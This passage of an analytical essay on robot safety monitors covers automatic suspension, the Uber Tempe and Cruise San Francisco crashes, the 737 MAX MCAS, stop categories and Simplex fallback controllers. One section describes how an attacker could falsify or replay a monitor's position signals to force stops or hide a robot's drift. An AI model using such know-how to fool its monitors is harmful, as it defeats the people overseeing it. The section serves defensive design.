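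However, automatic suspension does not remove the conflict of interest, because the company that pays for false suspensions usually also chooses the boundary, the waiting time and the sensitivity of the monitor. It can design the system to accept more risk to avoid false suspensions, as the manager would have done on the day, and every machine then repeats that choice. A fixed limit also rules out good exceptions along with bad ones.

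### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

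| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman but the system classifies her as a vehicle; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The system reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and drops her earlier track each time |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system predicts a collision, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
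| 0.2 | The suppression ends; an alert sounds as the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than the design allowed. During the pause, the system rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the pause because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

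The operator received no alert when the pause began, so in effect the system depended on a decision she had not been told to make. She had spent most of the previous five seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and she looked up about a second before impact. When the pause ended, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe.

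The lost second alone does not explain the death. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and named Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. By the time the pause began, the system could no longer have prevented the collision within its own braking limits, though it could have reduced the speed. The system had lost more time earlier because Uber had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. An attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

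The investigators also accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. They objected that Uber combined it with a rule against braking merely to lessen a crash, which removed a layer of protection.

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car (the count does not show how many followed a needless stop). But a false audible alert at 1.2 seconds would have done almost no harm, and the design held back the alert along with the braking.

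Two comparisons suggest that Uber's car could have braked earlier with tolerable drawbacks. Volvo's emergency braking was off during autonomous driving because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, assuming perfect sensors, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed action suppression in stages and reported no increase in false hard braking. However, it was by then testing at up to 25 mph, down from 45, so this does not show how often the car would have braked needlessly on the original route.

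The case also gives some support to the money argument. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. But it halted all its road tests the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor ordered the suspension of its testing privileges. People who lose money from a stop do sometimes order one promptly, at least after someone has died. An automatic rule matters more for flags raised before anyone is hurt.

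### How often monitors are wrong

The thousand-robot example assumes one false alarm per 1,000 hours. With the original costs, suspension would remain worthwhile under the rule at up to one false alarm per ten hours, although each robot would then wrongly lose its permission about twice a day. Recently measured false-alarm rates for learned driving systems are far higher than either figure.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that uses a driving planner's internal data to estimate whether its plan will lead to a collision. They tested it on recorded city driving with four planners. It caught 34 to 54% of the dangerous episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84% with one every 30 seconds. In *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), changes to another driving monitor cut its false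 triggers from nine to two in just under six minutes of ordinary driving. That is still about 20 an hour, though an estimate from two events is very loose.

At 20 false alarms an hour, the fleet of 1,000 robots would produce 400,000 false flags a day and two real ones. The chance that a given flag was real would be about 0.0005%, far below the threshold, and no robot would finish a round. But these driving monitors predict whether the next few seconds will be dangerous, so the natural response is to brake briefly, which makes F tiny. In simulated emergencies, where about half the plans were dangerous, braking whenever Xiong and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Eide and Holt similarly reserve mild responses, such as closer monitoring, for triggers that are usually wrong.

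Monitors for robot arms have better reported results, partly because researchers count false alarms per task rather than per hour. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), false alarms interrupted between about 1% and 13% of successful attempts, depending on the task and the monitor. One monitor caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, but its median alarm came ten steps after the failure had begun.

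Test conditions can also flatter a monitor. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a detector watched a real arm reach for a door handle. It caught 82.3% of the anomalous camera frames, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. However, one frame in five in that test was anomalous. If the figure were one in 1,000 and the detector performed identically otherwise, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. (It also missed a collision between the arm and the handle.)

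Designers can trade one error for the other by choosing how to combine signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a robot's camera images look unfamiliar and whether its planned actions have become erratic. Requiring both signs to raise an alarm gave far fewer false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm on either sign gave earlier warnings and caught more failures, and the paper recommends considering this option where a failure could endanger people. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that letting any one of several detectors raise the alarm may increase false alarms. An alarm on either sign looks right for the care home, where M is large, but a warehouse handling cardboard boxes behind a fence might reasonably require both.

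Some monitors have a mathematical limit on false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) starts from a barrier certificate, a function meant to prove that a system will stay out of its unsafe states. If the certificate is valid, the probability of an alarm within a set period cannot exceed a level the designer chooses, and in tests the observed rates stayed below that level. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor may still miss real faults.

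### Context, trust and field data

A carer standing beside the robot may know that the home has since approved the dementia wing, while the monitor still has the old map. Such gaps are hard to prevent because engineers often use machine learning where they cannot write down the full operating conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about aircraft landing by camera, and adds that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data its learned parts depend on. The monitor can therefore also miss unfamiliar conditions. If a robot were in its own corridor, in daytime, at walking pace, the boundary monitor would raise no flag, even if reflections from a newly polished floor were unlike anything in the robot's training data.

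This is a strong argument for letting people suspend the robot as well, and for reviewing suspensions quickly. It justifies asking a person first only when the hazard develops slowly, a false stop is expensive, and someone with better information than the monitor is available to answer. A worn battery that will fail some time this month might qualify, but a robot moving among frail residents does not. A carer who knows about the new approval can correct a false suspension within minutes, whereas if the robot needed permission to stop, a carer who didn't know about the approval would leave it running while she found out.

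Repeated false alarms also reduce staff's trust in the monitor. In the example, a home with three robots would have a false alarm about every two and a half weeks and a real fault about twice a year. After the fifth false alarm, staff may ask the supplier to widen the limits, or find a way to switch the monitor off. A company that counts only late lunches will leave this loss of trust out of F. Multiplying F by ten to allow for it would raise the threshold to only 1%, still well below 9%. But if staff disable the monitor, the company also loses the 99% detection, which no value of F can account for.

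But false alarms would damage an approval rule at least as badly. A manager who has learned to expect false alarms will refuse to approve the stop, and the faulty robot will keep working. If suspension is automatic, the same manager may still release a faulty robot too easily, but only after it has stopped.

The objection about thresholds is harder to answer. Eide and Holt concede that they have no deployment data, validated thresholds or false-positive rates for their scheme, and they ask operators to supply them. Settings chosen on test data can also work less well on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one type of monitor to interrupt 5% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 26.5% on new tasks. Xiong and colleagues point out that they could not have measured a rate of one false alarm an hour, because their test recordings lasted only 50 minutes.

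To be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a false alarm. A fleet of 1,000 robots collects that in three hours, whereas a care home with three robots running 20 hours a day needs 50 days. Until then, the home has to rely on someone else's guess at the false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to set tight limits and reduce the disruption from each suspension, for instance by having a carer ready to take over the trolleys.

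Missed faults take longer to count than false suspensions. Someone reviews every false suspension, but a missed fault raises no flag and may be discovered only when something goes wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking such misses in the field, for example how often a car fails to recognise snowfall that should end its permission to drive itself, and adjusting the threshold if the rate is too high. In the thousand-robot fleet, a monitor that detects 99% of faults would miss one every 50 days, and one that detects 97% would miss one about every 17 days, so the company would need several months to tell which it had bought.

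## When does automatic enforcement cause harm of its own?

The comparison for the thousand robots rests on the assumption that a suspended robot does no harm except to delay someone's lunch. That is roughly true of a tray robot parked by a wall, but not of a machine holding a person in the air or a car that has just run someone over.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so the machine coasts to rest or its brakes stop it. In a Category 1 stop, the controls bring the machine to rest and then cut the power. In a Category 2 stop, the controls bring the machine to rest but leave the power on.

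The safest stop category depends on the machine and the hazard, not on the category's number. On a circular saw without a brake, a Category 0 stop leaves the blade spinning until friction slows it, whereas a Category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it sooner. A Category 2 stop keeps a hoist's motor holding its load, but a control fault could then set the machine moving again and injure a fitter whose arm is inside it.

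The categories also differ in how much of the machine must still be working. Category 0 needs very little of it to work, so it suits a machine whose controller has failed. Category 2 relies on the controller, which may be the faulty part, to keep the machine still.

Suppose an automatic stop triggers when the patient-moving robot from *ARC-2* is halfway between a bed and a wheelchair, with the patient's weight on its arms. After a Category 0 stop, the arms may sag or drop unless they have brakes that hold without power. If the brakes hold, the patient hangs between bed and chair until someone finds the manual release. A Category 2 stop holds the patient steady and lets the robot lower him afterwards, if its controls still work. Eide and Holt conclude that the choice of category should be based on a risk assessment rather than set by default.

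### Finishing the lift before stopping

Eide and Holt turn this into a six-step "safe transition protocol", which applies whenever a breach is serious enough to narrow the robot's permission or withdraw it. With the patient in mid-air, it would go as follows:

1. **Fallback control.** The robot loses its full permission and switches to a mode with fewer capabilities and known safety margins.
2. **Reduced speed and autonomy.** It keeps only as much of either as it needs to reach a safe intermediate state.
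3. **Completion to a safe intermediate state.** It lowers the patient back onto the bed, or onto the chair if that is closer.
4. **Handover.** It calls a qualified person and reports its state, what triggered the call and what the person has to do.
5. **Controlled stop.** If nobody takes over in time, it makes a Category 1 or Category 2 stop, depending on the task and the surroundings.
6. **Emergency stop.** For some breaches, it cuts the power at once, whatever it is doing.

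The robot is permitted to do less from the first step, but it physically stops only near the end. This order also makes it less dangerous if a nurse takes four minutes to arrive instead of one, because the patient should already be lying on something when the robot calls her. The home must still specify in advance what qualifications she needs, how long the robot waits for her, and what happens if nobody qualified is on duty.

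Three kinds of breach, which Eide and Holt call hard safety invariants, can bypass the earlier steps: a collision, a force above the permitted limit, and a sudden exit from the ODD, such as when a door opens into an uncleared area. Any of these triggers the protocol, whatever the robot's other scores, and may require a Category 0 stop "regardless of task state".

This exception brings back much of the problem that the protocol is meant to solve. A robot lifting a patient will quite likely exceed a force limit if the patient slips or grabs the bed rail, and that is a bad moment to cut the power. The tray robot's drive through the fire door is also a sudden ODD exit, and a Category 0 stop could leave it blocking the doorway. Eide and Holt write only that such breaches "may" require the immediate stop, so whoever approves the robot has to decide in advance, for each task, which breaches do.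 A force breach might require the robot to release pressure immediately during a lift, but to cut power when it is pinning someone against a wall.

The protocol sets no time limits either. Eide and Holt say that the tolerable delay depends on the task, and they ask practitioners to supply timings. Time limits matter most at the third step, where a robot that may be faulty continues to handle a person. Twenty seconds of slow lowering is probably acceptable if the fault is in the navigation map, but even five seconds might be too long if it is in the force sensor. Eide and Holt also have not tested the protocol on a real robot or in simulation.

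The third step also assumes that the robot knows enough about its situation to finish safely. A driverless car in San Francisco lacked that knowledge in October 2023.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in the city. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, one of its cars was waiting at a red light, without passengers, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled.

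The law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out an investigation for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The timings below come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the two documents into one sequence of events.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
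|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The front left wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
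| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | The front left wheel spins against the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

The car pulled over because Cruise had designed it to do so after some collisions. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Clearing the lane is often right after a side impact, but a driver who has hit someone head-on should not move at all. The software misclassified a head-on collision as a side impact.

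Cruise had reasons not to leave its cars in the road. The city had already complained that Cruise's vehicles obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and other driverless cars, including Waymo's, have also stalled in the street. The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a strategy that Koopman considers inadequate in complex situations like this one. The car had already stopped, and moving it to reduce the risk of another crash could not help the woman trapped underneath.

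The car's wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and has then lost track of her should not move again without at least an override from a remote assistant.

The timings support this argument. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and one of them reportedly saw the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps. This account comes from notes of an internal Cruise interview, because the staff concerned did not speak to Quinn Emanuel. Waiting would have kept the car in the lane for a few more seconds, but it would have given somebody a chance to see what had happened.

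Another automatic response limited the harm. The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if the wheel slip had not triggered the degraded mode. That check could not recognise a person, but it detected that the car was not moving as commanded and stopped the car. Simple monitors like this may be especially useful after a collision, when the system's more detailed model of its surroundings is least reliable.

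On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. The suspension had no set length, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order on the testing permit, the DMV said that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise had failed to disclose it at a meeting on 3 October. Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car, as IoT World Today reported in *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*.

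Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials on 3 October, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it in several meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud to the DMV, although more than 100 employees had been told of it by then. The firm found no proof of intent to mislead. But it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so this part of its account is one-sided. Its review also did not cover the safety of the cars.

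Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Cruise's description of the defect may be too narrow. The company wrote that the problem could arise with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but Koopman concludes from the technical analysis that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the wheel ran over her. An update that handles only people lying in the road would not cover every collision that ends with someone under the car.

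A car in doubt should not always brake and stay put. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 systems. According to the recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the cars could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which raised the risk of a crash.

### The 737 MAX

An automatic intervention can cause harm when it acts on a false reading and then repeats itself, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

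Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It is only a partial analogy for the care-home monitor because it was a handling aid and suspended nothing, but it did act on the aircraft without anyone's approval when a sensor reading crossed a limit.

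The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and reviewed its design for more than 20 months. According to the summary of that review (FAA, 2020), MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full command took about nine seconds.

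Pilots could counter MCAS's nose-down command with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, by a fixed amount regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. If the pilots did not fully undo each command, the commands added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

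The pilots did have a way to shut MCAS off for good, with a pair of cutout switches between their seats. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight met the same fault, used the switches and landed at their destination. From that flight the FAA concluded that an average crew could diagnose the failure and deal with it, and after the first crash it ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure. The second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA now says that neither crew could effectively manage the stabiliser and the many simultaneous warnings in the cockpit. (The FAA had certified the original design, so it was partly reviewing its own work.)

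An override is therefore weak protection if people must find it quickly while confused by the fault itself. The FAA later set a stricter standard, under which safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

In November 2020 the FAA approved three main changes to MCAS:

- The software compares both sensors, and MCAS does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
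- MCAS can activate only once for each period of high angle of attack. Pilots can interrupt it, but when they release the switch it can complete no more than the remainder of the original command. A new activation is possible only after the angle has dropped well below the threshold.
- MCAS stops moving the stabiliser at a point that leaves the pilots enough control through the column.

The FAA made the changes compulsory in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

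If the sensors disagree for longer than a specified time, the software switches off the whole speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight, as Aviation Today (2020) reported. This is a latched automatic suspension of the intervention itself. Two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong, so the software does not choose between them. The suspension also does little harm, because the aircraft does not normally fly in the conditions where the column feels too light. Switching MCAS off would have been a much harder decision if every landing had depended on it.

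### When the monitor fails or someone attacks it

A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft without noticing. The sensor's wiring was sound, so checks for a broken circuit could not detect the error, and the aircraft's computers passed on its incorrect angle readings labelled "valid".

One fault can also make a machine both stop needlessly and miss real dangers. Justia's *Ford Escape 2023* lists a recall of cars that left the factory with a misaligned radar. The cruise control could mistake an overhead object for an obstacle and slow or stop the car. Emergency braking, which used the same radar, could be weakened or lost. An owner who noticed only the needless braking might well conclude that the system was too sensitive.

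Attackers can try to cause either error. Eide and Holt warn that false signals could force dangerous stops or hide a robot's real drift from its approved behaviour. In the care home, an attacker who could falsify the position signal might make every robot appear to be outside its corridor at noon and stop lunch from being served. They could also replay yesterday's positions so that the record showed no problem while a robot wandered through the dementia wing.

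Suspending robots automatically but requiring a manager to reinstate them makes false readings more useful to an attacker. One false reading suspends a robot in a second, and the robot stays suspended until the manager has investigated and signed. If each case takes her an hour, an attacker who triggers ten suspensions a day can fill her whole working day and pressure her to sign without investigating. This helps anyone who wants a compromised robot back at work.

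Eide and Holt ask for redundant monitors, for monitoring components that verify one another's integrity, and for a separate check for anomalies in the monitoring data. Redundant monitors also need a rule for combining their signals. If the robot stops only when two monitors agree, an attacker must falsify both to force a stop but can prevent one by silencing either monitor. If either monitor can stop the robot, falsifying one is enough to force a stop, but the attacker must silence both to prevent it. A home could require one alarm to withdraw permission for the next delivery and two to stop the robot abruptly in mid-task. For a collision or a crushing force, though, waiting for a second alarm could be worse than a false stop.

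A failed monitor raises no flags, so its log looks the same as it would if the robot had never misbehaved. Designers can guard against this by making the robot's permission to work depend on a regular signal from the monitor and lapse if the signal stops. The robot should then take no new work, but it should finish lowering its patient, since the loss of the monitor does not by itself mean that anything is wrong with the lift.

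Eide and Holt leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs a formal safety rating, which would limit how often it may fail when needed. If a home relies on this mechanism to keep a faulty robot away from residents, it is hard to see why the mechanism should meet a lower standard than the robot's brakes.

### Choosing the physical action separately

After the San Francisco collision, the car took a twentieth of a second to begin the wrong manoeuvre, while Cruise kept its driverless permits for 22 days. A better rule could have suspended the car's permission to keep driving as soon as it hit a pedestrian, and required a person to look before deciding to move it.

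Permission and movement can follow different rules, because whether a car should keep its permission depends mainly on how likely it is to be faulty, while whether it should move after a crash depends on what is around and beneath it. The cost rule from the thousand-robot example applies here too. Even if blocking the lane cost $100,000 on average, including the risk of a rear-end collision, and dragging a trapped person cost $2,000,000, moving would be better only if the chance that someone was trapped was below about 5%. When a car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, there is no plausible basis for putting the chance that low.

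The same separation gives different physical actions in the other cases, although permission shrinks automatically in all of them.

| Situation | Permission | Physical action |
|---|---|---|
| Tray robot enters an unassessed wing | Withdrawn | Roll clear of the fire door, then stop |
| Robot develops a fault while lifting a patient | No new tasks | Lower the patient if the controls can be trusted; otherwise hold still and call for help |
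| Driverless car hits a pedestrian | Withdrawn | Brake, then stay still until a person has checked |
| Aircraft's two angle sensors disagree | MCAS off for the rest of the flight | Keep flying, with the pilots in control |

Designers can do most of this assessment in advance, task by task, as New Horizons' engineers did when they decided that their spacecraft should not stop near Pluto. But a machine that chooses from a prepared list of actions, as Cruise's software did, still has to identify its situation correctly. Where it might not, designers should favour the action that would do the least harm if the machine is wrong.

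A company that dislikes interruptions could abuse this flexibility by defining the "safe intermediate state" as the end of the lunch round, so that a suspended robot would carry on working much as before. The permission to finish therefore needs its own limits on time, distance and force, and the robot should lose that permission automatically if it exceeds any of them, as it did its original permission to work.

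## Can the system decide for itself when to resume?

A robot that needs a manager's authorisation to restart may stand idle all afternoon after a two-second fault. Control engineers can instead let the machine return to normal work by itself once it meets conditions that its designers have proved safe. This is the strongest alternative to human reinstatement, because the proof holds at any hour and doesn't depend on how busy the manager is.

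### Two controllers and a switch

Most designs for automatic return build on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for systems whose best controller is too complicated to verify. Simplex pairs this advanced controller, often a neural network in recent designs, with a simpler, verified baseline controller that may do little more than stop the machine. A decision module checks at short intervals what the advanced controller is about to do and, if that would be unsafe, gives control to the baseline controller while there is still time to avoid harm. The F-16's automatic collision avoidance has the same structure, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller.

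*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines when there is still time for the baseline controller to take over. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint at that moment. It is recoverable if the baseline controller, taking over there, would keep the system in recoverable states from then on. All recoverable states are admissible, but some admissible states are not recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

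*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the switching rules formally. Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The forward switching condition hands control to the baseline controller and must be true whenever f(s, a) is outside R. The reverse switching condition hands control back and may be true only when the forward condition is false.

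A system that starts in R stays in R, and so remains safe. If the advanced controller's next action would keep the system in R, the decision module allows it. Otherwise the baseline controller acts instead, and by the definition of R its action also keeps the system there. The same reasoning applies at every later step, however bad the advanced controller is and however recently it went wrong. Returning control too early therefore leads at worst to another handover, and Phan and colleagues say that the choice of reverse switching condition does not affect safety.

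If the monitor and the baseline controller work as their designers proved, delaying the return until a person approves it adds no safety and can do harm. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the baseline controller for an insulin pump turns the pump off. If nobody were on duty to approve restarting it, a diabetic patient could be left without insulin all night, which would be unsafe.

The traditional Simplex design, however, had no automatic return to the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues report that the baseline controller kept control permanently once it took over, and that in the original papers the advanced controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. Simplex therefore began with automatic suspension and human reinstatement, like the asymmetric rule, although nobody had to record a reason.

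Some later designs return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. Others are latched, and Hobbs and colleagues list several ways to release them, such as a fixed time, a particular position, or a human operator who returns control "after assessing the problem". For drones, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) allows the monitor to return control once the unverified function's behaviour becomes acceptable. If it never does, the drone continues under the recovery function.

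### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres a second. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before the brakes act, and its braking distance is v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. It needs 3 metres in all, so the decision module gives control to the baseline controller at 3 metres. (A real designer would add a margin, because this robot stops with its bumper touching the wall.)

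The baseline controller stops the robot and then backs it away at half a metre a second. Suppose the module also returns control at 3 metres. Once the robot backs past that point, the advanced controller, whose target is still beyond the wall, drives it forward again until it is closer than 3 metres and the baseline controller takes over. Control can switch back and forth like this several times a second. The same switching could occur with the robot standing still at 3 metres if the distance reading varied by a centimetre.

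Engineers call this chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out motors and other actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and give passengers an unpleasant ride. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) adds the more serious problem that two controllers that are each stable on their own can make a system unstable if control passes between them too often.

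One remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the return threshold further out than the switching threshold. If the module returns control at 4 metres, the robot has to travel a metre before it can trigger another switch. That takes half a second at full speed, or about 1.4 seconds from a standing start if it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Mehmood and colleagues generalise this idea. They measure how safely a state lies inside the recoverable set, and return control only when that margin is more than m times the one that triggers a switch, so no new switch can happen for at least m time steps.

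The other remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period during which the baseline controller keeps control whatever happens. With a dwell time of five seconds, the baseline controller can take over at most 12 times a minute. The distance condition must also remain, because the robot may still be too close to the wall after five seconds.

Both remedies stop the flicker, but the robot still tries to drive through the wall. With a return threshold of 4 metres, it sets off, control is taken from it at 3 metres, and it stops about 1.3 metres from the wall and backs away again. The cycle takes just under nine seconds, so the robot makes about 400 attempts an hour, all of them safe, without ever delivering anything. The five-second dwell time makes no difference, because stopping and backing away already takes seven seconds.

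### Retraining the controller

Phan and colleagues try to reduce the repeated attempts by retraining the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is in charge. During this time, the network runs in shadow mode, proposing actions that the machine does not carry out. A simulation predicts where each proposed action would have led. If the action would have triggered the forward switch, the network receives a large penalty. Otherwise, it receives a reward for performance. The network should then be less likely to repeat its mistake when it regains control.

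The penalty matters because a network protected from its mistakes may not learn to avoid them. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. When they replaced each unsafe action with a safe one and trained only on the replacement, the controller went wrong in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the unsafe actions in the training data and penalised them, it went wrong in none.

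Phan and colleagues tried retraining the network after a takeover on a small simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rule for returning control uses hysteresis. At the top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and gives control back once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in charge for 70,974 time steps in total. The network was retrained once for each of those steps. They then tested the network without any protection, from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

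| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After about 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

The rover seems to have become more hesitant before it improved, since it ran out of time more often midway through the process. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped the original network less than the 71,000 updates did, probably because the updates concentrated on places the rover visited.

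In the second study, Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so it has to detect the danger early. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The baseline controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network in none.

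These results are the best evidence that a machine can remove a cause by itself, but both studies were simulations. The rover also faced the same obstacles in training and testing, and Phan and colleagues say it coped well "but not perfectly" with new ones. They assume that the controllers know the full state of the system, which a faulty sensor would prevent. They also compute the penalties with a model of the machine or the patient. If the network went wrong because the model did not fit the patient, retraining on that model could reproduce the same error.

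The penalty also applies only to actions that would trigger the switch, so a network trained this way learns to avoid only what the monitor can detect. In the care home, a robot trained with a boundary monitor would learn to stay in its corridor, but not to slow down for a resident with a walking frame.

Retraining also complicates approval, because the controller that resumes work is no longer the one the home assessed. That is probably acceptable for a rover that has to avoid rocks. But a manager who approved the home's robot before it was retrained would have little idea what she was responsible for afterwards.

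### Twelve seconds on the pavement

Jäger and colleagues show how much a dwell time can slow a robot down. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of a path along a pavement. Its advanced controller is learned, and its baseline controller is a standard path-following method limited to half a metre a second. They ran almost 1.2 million simulations, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths, to find out how long the baseline controller needs to bring the robot back. The slowest recovery within the region where they trusted the baseline controller took 12.45 seconds. They made this the dwell time, so even a small slip keeps the robot at low speed for more than 12 seconds.

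On a square track with sharp corners, the learned controller alone strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. With the baseline controller as backup, it strayed no more than 0.708 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.73 to 0.49 metres a second. A second learned controller, which Jäger and colleagues had deliberately left half-trained, strayed up to 2.753 metres alone and 0.936 metres with the backup. On a gently curving track, the first controller hardly needed the backup and lost almost no speed.

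The figure of 0.936 metres was within the limit, but the analysis had predicted at most 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to the track's sharp corners, which produced situations their simulations had not covered.

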